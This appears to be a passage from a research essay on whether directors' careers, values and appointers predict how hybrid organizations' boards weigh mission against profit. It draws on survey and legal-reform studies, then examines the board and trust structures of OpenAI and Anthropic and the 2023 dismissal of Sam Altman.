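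Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, provide broader evidence that a board reflects its organization's existing identity. They surveyed 70 social enterprises affiliated with the Schwab Foundation. Those that identified strongly with either business or social welfare, which they call conforming hybrids, tended to follow that sector's usual advice on boards. Businesses are usually advised to have a small, powerful board that includes investors, and charities a larger one that includes people from the community they serve. The other enterprises, which they call dissenting hybrids, ignored the advice, combined parts of both models or invented their own arrangements.

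They suspect that some conforming enterprises call themselves hybrids mainly to appeal to more supporters. If so, a board made up entirely of investors' representatives would be a useful sign of a weak social mission, even if those directors never changed a decision. However, the survey recorded only whether funders and clients had seats, not directors' professional backgrounds.

### What the choice of cases can and cannot show

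Curran and Ozcan began with 12 charities. Too few had managed to borrow, so the researchers added four that had and two that had not. This was a sensible way to learn how charities obtain loans, but the proportion that borrowed, eight out of 18, can't be used to estimate how often charities succeed in borrowing. Mair and colleagues drew their sample from enterprises that a foundation had picked as successful, which excludes hybrids ruined by their boards.

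Choosing cases because something dramatic happened can also make a type of board look more dangerous than it is. In a hypothetical group of 200 hybrids, 100 have mixed boards and 100 have boards of one kind. Ten of the mixed boards and five of the others have a crisis. A researcher who studies only the crises will find that two-thirds involved mixed boards, but will miss that 90% of mixed boards had no crisis.

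A few cases can still disprove a universal claim. One former head of a large company who opposes borrowing shows that a commercial career doesn't always lead to a commercial vote. Cases can also establish the order of events, as they did for the British charities. But they can't show how often boards of each kind put income first, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

There is even less evidence on benefit corporations, and the statistics on their directors are too sparse to estimate how careers affect the way boards balance mission and profit. The legal form is fairly new, many of the companies are private, and outsiders rarely learn of even one real conflict, let alone the dozens a researcher would need.

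Which companies choose to become benefit corporations would be easier to study, but it would not show what directors do when the mission reduces profit. Founders who care about a mission may both recruit directors from charities and adopt the legal form, in which case a link between the two would reflect the founders' wishes. Adopting the form also costs little at first, unlike turning down a profitable contract.

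### Ben & Jerry's against its owners

The dispute at Ben & Jerry's is unusually well documented because the independent directors sued Unilever, the company's owner, after it overrode them in 2022. Their powers came from the 2000 sale contract, not from a benefit-corporation statute. The two sides settled in December 2022.

Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, less than two years after their earlier dispute ended. It accused Unilever of trying to silence its activism and dismantle its board (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's.

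That month Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on how long directors could serve. The chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had founded a policy research group called the Oakland Institute, had already served longer than that and lost her seat, as did other long-standing directors. The limit applied regardless of directors' careers or opinions, and many companies have similar ones. But it took effect during a lawsuit, and the people it disqualified included the leader of the side that was suing.

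Unlike Bangladesh's standing term limits for microfinance directors, this term limit can't help researchers isolate the directors' influence, because an owner already in conflict with the board introduced it. The effect of losing those directors on the company's later decisions will be hard to separate from the effect of having an owner that wanted a change.

The two sides disagree about what has happened to the mission. In June 2026 the co-founder Ben Cohen said that Magnum was destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing President Trump (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). Magnum replied that the brand was still a "bold voice for social justice". In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charitable arm, warned that it might be unable to keep operating unless its funding resumed. Magnum said it was "firmly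 committed" to providing the money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

On August 21 a federal judge dismissed most of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever. Claims about payments and the company's governance survived, and Magnum replaced Unilever in the case (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*).

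Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). In September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behavior and of fostering a toxic culture as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). This allegation comes from one side in a bitter dispute, but if it is true, Magnum had a reason unrelated to activism to want a new chair.

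The newcomers' careers look much like that of the chair who left. The share of directors with mission backgrounds might have changed little over a year in which the owner rewrote the eligibility rules and former directors continued to fight it in court. An analyst would have learned much more by asking who can remove a director and who can change the conditions for serving.

The case is also weaker evidence about careers than it first appears. The independent directors' job was to protect the social mission, so a retired banker in the same seat might also have voted to stop the sales in 2021, just as businesspeople on British charity boards came to protect the charities' reserves. Outsiders know about the conflict only because the directors refused to back down. If a board with the same backgrounds had quietly given way, there would be no lawsuit to study. The new directors' careers suggest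 that they will share the old board's aims, but they won't be seriously tested until they want to say something that Magnum expects to reduce its sales.

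## Survey experiments and boards changed by law

Selection effects make ordinary records of boards hard to interpret. Researchers can reduce this problem in two ways. They can give many directors the same hypothetical decision, so that differences in their answers don't come from differences between their organizations. They can also study a law that changed who sits on boards, because companies did not choose the change to suit their own plans.

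Surveys do not assign values or careers at random, so directors who answer differently may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Laws change real boards, but the laws researchers have studied most closely reserved seats for workers or women, not for members of a profession.

### A failing newspaper

Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, surveyed directors and chief executives in Sweden using five short scenarios, or vignettes, in which shareholders' interests conflicted with those of employees, customers, creditors or the local community. Four of the scenarios came from real lawsuits.

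One vignette was based on the British case of *Parke v. Daily News* (1962). A newspaper publisher was losing money, and its board decided to sell the company's assets and pay employees and pensioners more than the law required. The court held that only the shareholders should receive the proceeds. The vignette left out the company's name and industry. Directors rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed with each of two propositions, one favoring the shareholders and the other favoring the employees.

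No vignette offered a compromise that would satisfy everyone. Directors also couldn't simply give the answer the law required, because courts had not always sided with shareholders. Henry Ford lost when he wanted to use his company's surplus to benefit car buyers, but the owners of the Chicago Cubs won when they refused to install lights for night baseball, partly to protect the neighborhood.

The researchers contacted the directors and chief executives of all 288 listed Swedish companies. Replies came from 502 directors (about 37%) and 126 chief executives and deputies (30%). Sweden is useful for such a survey because trade unions may appoint two or three directors to the boards of most sizable companies, though never a majority. Unions had appointed 127 of the 502 directors who replied.

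Respondents also filled in a standard questionnaire that uses 40 short portraits of people to measure how much priority someone gives to ten basic values. The researchers subtracted each person's average score from their score on each value, to correct for people who rate everything highly. Directors who gave more weight to power, achievement and self-direction favored shareholders more, while those who gave more weight to universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, favored shareholders less.

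### Who appointed a director mattered more than values

Adams and colleagues averaged the answers into a score for "shareholderism", where 6 is the most favorable to shareholders. They left out the creditor vignette because answers to it did not fit the pattern of the rest. The table shows the share of the variation in scores explained by different facts about a director. The second row is the square of the reported correlation of −0.54.

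| Facts about the director | Variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Four values | 21% |
| Whether a union appointed them | 29% |
| Both | 37% |
| Both, plus gender, age, chief executive post, tenure and number of board seats | 41% |

Adams and colleagues stress that the director's role explained 16 percentage points of the variation in answers beyond what values explained. When role is counted first, whether a union appointed the director explains 29% of the variation, and the four values add only 8 points. Role and values overlap because union appointees tended to care less about power and achievement and more about universalism. Values still mattered, since they predicted the answers about equally well among union appointees and other directors, but role was the better single predictor.

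The newspaper case divided the two groups most sharply. Regular directors and chief executives mostly agreed with the shareholders' side (about 5.1 out of 6) and rejected the employees' side (about 2.3). Union appointees answered almost the opposite way (2.6 and 4.8). But when customers or the local community stood to lose, union appointees also favored the shareholders on average, though by a smaller margin than their colleagues, so a director who represents one group may not do much to protect the others.

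The survey did not record professions. Chief executives answered much like regular directors. Each additional board seat was associated with a score about 0.1 points higher, perhaps a selection effect in which shareholders prefer to nominate people who take their side. Accounting for the company's industry raised the variation explained from about 43% to 48%. However, adding many industry categories raises that figure somewhat even by chance, and a director's current company may have little to do with their earlier career.

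Profession may also be part of the union effect. Unions usually appoint one director for ordinary workers and another for white-collar staff, so a machine operator might sit beside a retired banker. The operator represents different people from the banker and has done different work. This survey can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap, or whether profession matters at all.

### The same method in 23 countries

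In *Shareholderism around the World*, Adams and Licht (2025) ran a refined version of the survey in 23 countries. They emailed 80,800 directors and received 1,109 replies, a response rate of about 1.4%. Around 42% of the respondents served on American boards.

The researchers compared their respondents with a large commercial database of directors. The mix of countries was broadly similar, but 45% of the respondents were executives, compared with 27% in the database. The comparison can't show whether the 1.4% of directors who answered the unsolicited email think differently from those who didn't.

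Directors who put more weight on others' welfare than on power and achievement were again less inclined to favor shareholders. However, everything the researchers measured explained only 11% to 15% of the variation in scores. In their most detailed breakdown, which explains 14.7%, the parts are:

- values, about 8 points
- laws and regulations where the company is based, about 3 points
- age, gender, executive role, a foreign upbringing and national income, about 2.5 points
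- the culture of the country where the director grew up, about 1 point

An analyst could compare two randomly chosen directors by guessing that the one with more shareholder-minded values will also give the more shareholder-minded answers. If values explain 8% of the variation in answers, and both measures follow a bell curve, that guess will be right about 59% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. With the 21% that values explained in Sweden, it would be right about 65% of the time. Values can therefore improve a forecast, but an analyst who relied on them to predict one director's vote would often be wrong.

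Gender was an even less dependable predictor. In Sweden, men scored about 0.4 points higher than women with similar values and roles, but in the international survey, women scored roughly 0.2 points higher than men. Results for women directors in microfinance also varied with the method.

Directors who had grown up outside the company's home country favored shareholders slightly less. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Shareholderism Around the World* (2025), Adams and Licht suggest that companies wanting a wider range of views may do better to look for such directors than to focus on gender. The support for such a hiring policy is thin, because the difference was only about 0.1 points (an eighth of a standard deviation) and was no longer significant once they accounted for both law and culture.

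Whether a company's home country had a common-law or a civil-law system made no consistent difference. Adams and Licht therefore doubt that lawmakers can change how directors think by telling them whose interests to consider. Directors of a public benefit corporation may likewise go on weighing interests as they did before, despite their duty to balance them. However, a country's legal tradition is a very broad measure, and a specific duty could still affect what directors do.

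### From an answer to a vote

Researchers use vignettes because real votes are private and no two companies face quite the same dilemma. But a director who answers a survey works alone, reads a neutral account of the problem and loses nothing by choosing either side. In a real meeting, management writes the briefing paper, colleagues argue, and someone usually proposes a compromise. These differences probably make personal values look more influential in a survey than they are in a boardroom.

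The Swedish survey also shows a gap between words and decisions. In the fifth vignette, respondents chose which of two statements of purpose a company should post on its website, one centered on shareholders and one promising to serve several groups. Regular directors and chief executives preferred the broader promise, though they had favored shareholders in the concrete cases about employees, customers and the community, including the decision about the newspaper.

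Even so, the directors who most favoured shareholders in the concrete cases were also more likely to prefer the shareholder statement. Public statements may therefore help to rank directors but be poor guides to what any one director will do when money is at stake. Adams and Licht acknowledge the larger gap and describe their results as basic stances that plausibly correlate with directors' final decisions, though neither survey tracked its respondents' later decisions to test this.

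### Worker directors in Germany

German law has required some companies to have worker directors since 1951, according to Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Boardroom*. These directors sit on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. In August 1994 a reform abruptly dropped this rule for newly incorporated companies but kept it for existing ones. A small company incorporated in July 1994 had to keep its worker directors, while a similar one incorporated in September did not need any.

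In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared companies incorporated on either side of that date. The change was abrupt, so the companies' later plans are unlikely to explain which side they fell on. The older companies might pay differently because of their age, so the researchers also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. For example, if stock corporations from just before the cutoff paid 3% more than those from just after it, and limited liability companies showed the same gap, the estimated effect of worker directors on pay would be zero.

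Jäger and colleagues found effects close to zero. Giving workers a third of the board seats had no detectable effect on wages or on how wages were distributed within companies. Collective agreements set many German wages, which could have left the boards with little to decide, but the researchers found no effect even at companies with particularly flexible pay. *Labor in the Boardroom*, a Cato Institute brief based on the paper, reports that the effects were also no larger in industries where few workers had collective agreements and pay varied widely.

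Worker directors may also have influenced investment. In the 2019 version of the paper, Jäger and colleagues emphasized that companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machinery. Economists had often predicted the opposite, reasoning that owners invest less if they expect workers to claim the returns. If workers care more about the company's future than about a quick raise, their directors might argue for investment, and that influence would not show up in a study of wages alone.

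Changing who holds a third of the seats can, in principle, change a board's decisions. The probabilities from the earlier voting example can be applied to a board of nine that decides by majority. If all nine directors back a profitable proposal with probability 0.7, it passes about 90% of the time. Replacing three of them with people who back it with probability 0.4 lowers this to about 74%. These figures assume that the other six vote independently. The three newcomers can block a proposal only if at least two of the six join them, so they can't change any outcome if the six settle their position before the meeting and vote together.

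The German result bears on professional background, although the law did not mention it, because worker directors have usually had different careers from the other directors, as well as representing different people. The reform gave them a third of board seats, and wages did not change. In Sweden, union appointees disagreed strongly with their colleagues about paying employees. The two countries' boards work differently, but together the results suggest that a minority of directors can hold very different views without changing how a company divides its money.

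### Norway's quota and the jobs it may have saved

In 2003 Norway passed a law that eventually required public limited companies to give women about 40% of board seats. Companies had until early 2008 to comply. The economists David Matsa and Amalia Miller compared these companies with Nordic companies the quota did not cover, including private companies in Norway.

The companies under the quota cut fewer jobs than the others. Their labor costs rose in comparison, and their short-term profits fell. The effects were strongest at companies that had no women on the board beforehand, as one would expect if the new directors were responsible. Unlike the German study, this one suggests that a large, compulsory change in a board can shift a decision in which the interests of employees and shareholders conflict.

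It's less clear that these boards put employees first. A company that keeps trained staff through a bad year saves the cost of hiring and training replacements later, so lower short-term profits could be an investment. The deadline also fell just before the financial crisis, which hit some of Norway's neighbors harder. Comparing public with private companies inside Norway helps only if the crisis affected both in the same way.

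Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar found that the quota lowered companies' market value, and that the new directors were younger and had less senior management experience than the men they joined. Matsa and Miller reply that the effect on jobs also appeared where boards had older and more experienced members. Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn later reexamined the effect on value and found no reliable loss. Their work weakens the claim that the quota harmed shareholders, but it doesn't directly test the finding about layoffs.

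Some companies avoided the quota by changing their legal form. If the most profit-minded owners were the most likely to do this, the companies that remained would have been more willing to keep workers regardless of who sat on their boards.

The quota provides only indirect evidence about directors' careers. It changed their gender, age and experience together, and no law required companies to appoint women from any particular field. Norway's result is consistent with the Swedish survey, in which women favored shareholders less than men did. Since the international survey found the reverse, a similar quota elsewhere might not save any jobs.

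### Officials and members on pension boards

Researchers can use American public pension funds to separate directors' financial knowledge from the group they represent. The funds' boards usually include state officials, members of the public and representatives elected by the fund's members. Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh studied how these boards invested in private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies outside the stock market.

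Funds with more state officials on the board earned lower returns, even though the officials had relatively strong financial education and experience. Their choices seemed to follow political convenience, and performance was worse where officials had received more campaign money from the finance industry. Boards dominated by elected members also did worse than others, but by less, apparently mainly because they lacked financial experience. Financial training evidently did not stop officials from pursuing other aims, so their expertise would be a misleading predictor of returns if one ignored how they got their seats.

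These results are weaker evidence of causation than the German and Norwegian studies because no reform changed the boards. State laws often fixed the mix of seats decades ago, so recent returns can't have determined it. But a state that gave politicians many seats may also have more political interference in its finances generally, which could lower returns even if the mix of seats had no effect.

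### Values against careers

These studies suggest that values are a better predictor than careers, but none has compared the two in the same group of directors. In the international survey, values predicted better than age and gender. Careers might also predict better than age and gender, because a career reflects many choices made over decades. But Adams and colleagues cite evidence that values form early in life, which suggests that people choose careers to fit their values more than they take on values from their careers. If so, a career would be a rough, publicly visible indicator of a person's values, and would add little to a direct measure of them.

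Outsiders can rarely do that, and a candidate who knew a board seat depended on a questionnaire could easily give the desired answers. But who appointed a director is often public, and in Sweden this alone predicted answers better than the four values did.

A direct comparison of directors by career would take little extra work. Adams and colleagues had already matched their respondents to records of each person's age, tenure and other board seats, and they could have added careers from public biographies. About 500 of the respondents were regular directors or chief executives. If half of them had spent their careers in finance, the sample would probably be large enough to detect a gap of a quarter of a point between that half and the other. The gap between union appointees and everyone else was about 1.3 points.

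## Who sits on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the Swedish survey, who had appointed a director predicted the director's answers better than the director's values did. Ordinary stockholders do not choose most of the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, so a record of either board needs to show who appointed each director as well as the director's professional background. Both boards changed during 2026, and Anthropic listed its shares on November 19.

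### OpenAI's board since 2023

The board that dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Nobody on the board came from banking, and investors had no seat.

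Only Altman and D'Angelo are still directors. The first new directors, who joined that month, were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Those who joined over the next 14 months included a retired general, a machine-learning professor and an infrastructure investor. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* lists nine directors in October 2025. Summers resigned the following month.

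In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed its nonprofit parent the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the group after the change, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation's special voting rights matter more than its stake because they let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update* adds that only the right to appoint is exclusive, so someone else might remove a director, but the Foundation would choose the successor.

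The table combines OpenAI's list of directors from mid-2026 with the three appointments it announced later that year. The Foundation's board fills every seat, and its directors choose their own successors.

| Director | Main career | Joined | Seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Software executive | 2023 | Both boards |
| Sam Altman | Start-up founder and investor; OpenAI's chief executive | Rejoined 2024 | Both boards |
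| Adam D'Angelo | Software founder; runs Quora | 2018 | Both boards |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and drug executive; later ran the Gates Foundation | 2024 | Both boards |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and Sony executive | 2024 | Both boards |
| Paul Nakasone | Army general; led the National Security Agency | 2024 | Both boards |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Investment banker and infrastructure investor | 2025 | Both boards |
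| David Vélez | Investor and banker; founded Nubank | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Robin Vince | Banker; runs BNY | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning professor | 2024 | Foundation only |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | Foundation only |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. Replacing that board takes six votes if all eleven directors vote. Kolter and Christiano, the two who don't sit on it, would need four of the other nine to vote against their own board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as "virtually identical" and their members as largely deferring to Altman. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together.

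The Foundation also has a stake in OpenAI, which the company valued at about $130 billion in October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That money would pay for charitable work, but it still gives the Foundation's directors a reason to want growth. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, as saying that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

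### Two bankers and an alignment researcher

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that two bank chiefs would join both of its boards. David Vélez worked at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the venture capital firm Sequoia before founding Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America. Robin Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer, and now runs BNY, an American bank that looks after securities for investors. With their arrival, three of the nine directors on the company's board came from finance, up from one of seven.

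The OpenAI Foundation credited both men with "pairing ambitious innovation with disciplined governance", and Taylor said their experience would be valuable as OpenAI served more businesses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments as preparation for going public, perhaps in 2027. If so, this is a selection effect, because OpenAI considered a listing first and then looked for directors investors would trust.

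Paul Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation explained its choice of Christiano by saying that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

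Christiano's views on AI risk are unusually easy to find. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Kolter is also a machine-learning researcher, and coding both men as "computer scientist" would not capture how worried Christiano is.

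OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, a second Foundation director would stop voting on the company's board and become an observer there, as Kolter already was. About seven weeks before the deadline, it filled that role by appointing Christiano, a newcomer, so no existing director had to give up a vote.

As a result, no voting member of the company's board has made a career in AI research. Kolter and Christiano do vote on the Foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Kolter chairs the committee. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all three still serve, researchers hold two of its five seats, a much larger share than on either board.

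### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic gives the power to appoint directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold no equity in the company and elect their own successors for one-year terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan. The Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

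The board has since grown to seven seats, four of which belong to the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had filled each seat as of October 7. The last column shows who decides each election now that the company is publicly listed.

| Director | Main career | Filled by | Now elected by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | AI researcher; Anthropic's chief executive | Common stockholders | Founders |
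| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Technology manager; Anthropic's president | Common stockholders | Founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor | Preferred stockholders | Founders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founded and ran Netflix | Trust | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Finance chief at large companies; later a White House official | Trust | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician; runs the drug company Novartis | Trust | Trust |
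| Vacant since May 2026 | Last held by Jay Kreps, a software founder | Trust | Trust |

Razavi has the seat that was reserved for later investors. Anthropic's prospectus describes no class of stock that would give outside investors their own seat after the listing, so the founders can now decide whether she stays.

Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026 gave the Trust its fourth director and a majority. The majority ended in May when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by others. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks tied votes, so he would decide a proposal that split the two groups unless a conflict of interest prevented it.

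The Trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but news reports up to the listing named no successor. In its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, Anthropic writes that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, lists the committee's members as Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold Trust seats, and neither has worked mainly in AI. Narasimhan has long experience of deciding whether a drug is safe enough to sell, which may be more relevant to the committee's work than his job title suggests. But the committee would have to rely on staff or outside advisers for knowledge of machine learning, while OpenAI put two machine-learning researchers on its equivalent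 committee.

### From alignment research to central banking

Two of the first five trustees, Christiano and Jason Matheny, had close ties to AI safety. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Foundation board. Matheny runs the research organization RAND and has long worked on risks from new technologies. The other three, including the current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, came from charities.

Matheny left within months because of a possible conflict of interest. Christiano left in April 2024 to work at the government's new AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post from that spring, warned that it might be "quite concerning" if other safety experts did not replace them. Anthropic announced the Trust's first choice of director, Kreps, that May.

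None of the later trustees has come from AI safety. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was a trustee until he left in 2026 to join Anthropic. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026 and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports four trustees and one empty seat at the end of October.

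Cuéllar's move is awkward for a body that is supposed to be independent of management. A trustee who hoped for a job at the company would have a reason to avoid upsetting its founders, though one departure doesn't show that trustees have that hope. Before joining the trust, Stubbs was Harvard's adviser on generative AI and helped the university get access to several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

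Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Judged by the trustees' careers, that is right. Anthropic's prospectus names four fields of expertise for the trustees: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke cover the last three between them. Stubbs has scientific training and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. None of them covers AI safety, although the next trustee could.

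When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) defended its choices by saying it wants trustees with expertise "across a wide range of areas". Daniela Amodei said that his experience of economic crises would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers. This is a good reason to appoint one economist, but it doesn't explain why people from other fields replaced two AI safety specialists.

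How much this matters depends on what trustees do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main task is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. The community bank results also suggest that filling the Trust with AI researchers would carry its own risks. But trustees also have to notice when a director they chose is overseeing safety badly, which is hard for people who must rely on the company to explain the evidence.

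The trustees' careers also differ from those of the directors they elect. All four trustees come from charities, universities, government or research institutes, while all four directors the Trust has chosen, including Kreps, made their careers mainly in companies. An analyst predicting Anthropic's behaviour from these backgrounds would expect it to lean towards its mission if they classified the trustees, but towards profit if they classified the directors.

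### What the founders' share does

Before the listing, Anthropic planned to issue a single share of Class F stock to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share pays nothing, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot reduce that percentage. Stokel-Walker described the same arrangement on the day of the listing.

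| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote a share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | General matters, 50.1% in total | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
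| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of directors | None |

Founder control is common among technology companies. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have ordinary corporate boards elected by stockholders, and their founders hold most of the votes. Founders usually get those votes from shares that carry, say, ten votes each, and lose power as they sell or give the shares away. Anthropic's founders will not lose power when they part with their shares.

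Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and all seven together own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2%. At ten votes a share, that 2% would carry about 17% of the vote, but with the Class F share the founders keep at least 50.1% of the vote.

The founders vote the share as a group, and four who agree can decide how to use it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so those holders would decide the outcome. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

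Anthropic's stated reason is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the people making this judgment benefit from it. The founders also have some say over nominations through Daniela Amodei, who sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq does not require that committee to be independent because it treats Anthropic as a controlled company.

When the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. This slows a takeover, because stockholders can replace only about a third of the board in a year. By default, Delaware law also lets them remove directors on such a board only for cause.

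### How stockholders could override the Trust

From the start, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic planned to raise the required majority as the Trust gained seats. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the public filing, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

The charter that loops examined in October allows the Trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust agrees and supermajorities of several classes of stock approve. It does not include a power to dissolve the Trust, so loops infers that this power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit whom the Trust can elect.

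Employees now have a role in this too. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to give them stock with a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust is therefore better protected from outside investors than from founders and employees. If employees' wealth depends on the share price, they may not always side with the trustees in a dispute over a delayed product.

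Anthropic warns in its prospectus that public stockholders, who hold Class A shares, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But the listing made it much easier for them to sue over how directors balance profit and mission, because the $2 million ownership threshold for listed companies now applies.

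## What AI lab boards did when safety and commerce conflicted

The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic meet in private, and neither company publishes their votes. The closest view of either boardroom comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. At the trial in spring 2026, former directors testified about why they had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

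### Why the directors dismissed Sam Altman

Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, four of OpenAI's six directors, removed Altman. At the time they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In court, former directors blamed a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley testified that Altman's behavior had caused repeated crises, that senior leaders had raised concerns, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

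None of these reasons concerns a particular product that the board wanted to hold back. McCauley did connect them to safety, because she doubted that the nonprofit board was overseeing the commercial arm effectively as the stakes were about to rise. But a researcher who codes the dismissal as a choice of safety over profit goes beyond what the directors said. They complained that they could not oversee their chief executive, and a banker might make that complaint as readily as an AI researcher.

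Toner testified that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, supplied the documents behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. If these two senior insiders had not gone around the chief executive, the outside directors might never have acted, whatever their professional backgrounds.

Those careers would have been a poor guide to the vote. Every director except Altman and Greg Brockman voted against Altman, including the other two entrepreneurs, D'Angelo and McCauley. Four of the six directors came from technology companies, so an analyst who expected directors with business careers to be less cautious would have forecast a four-to-two vote to keep him.

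### How staff and investors reversed the decision

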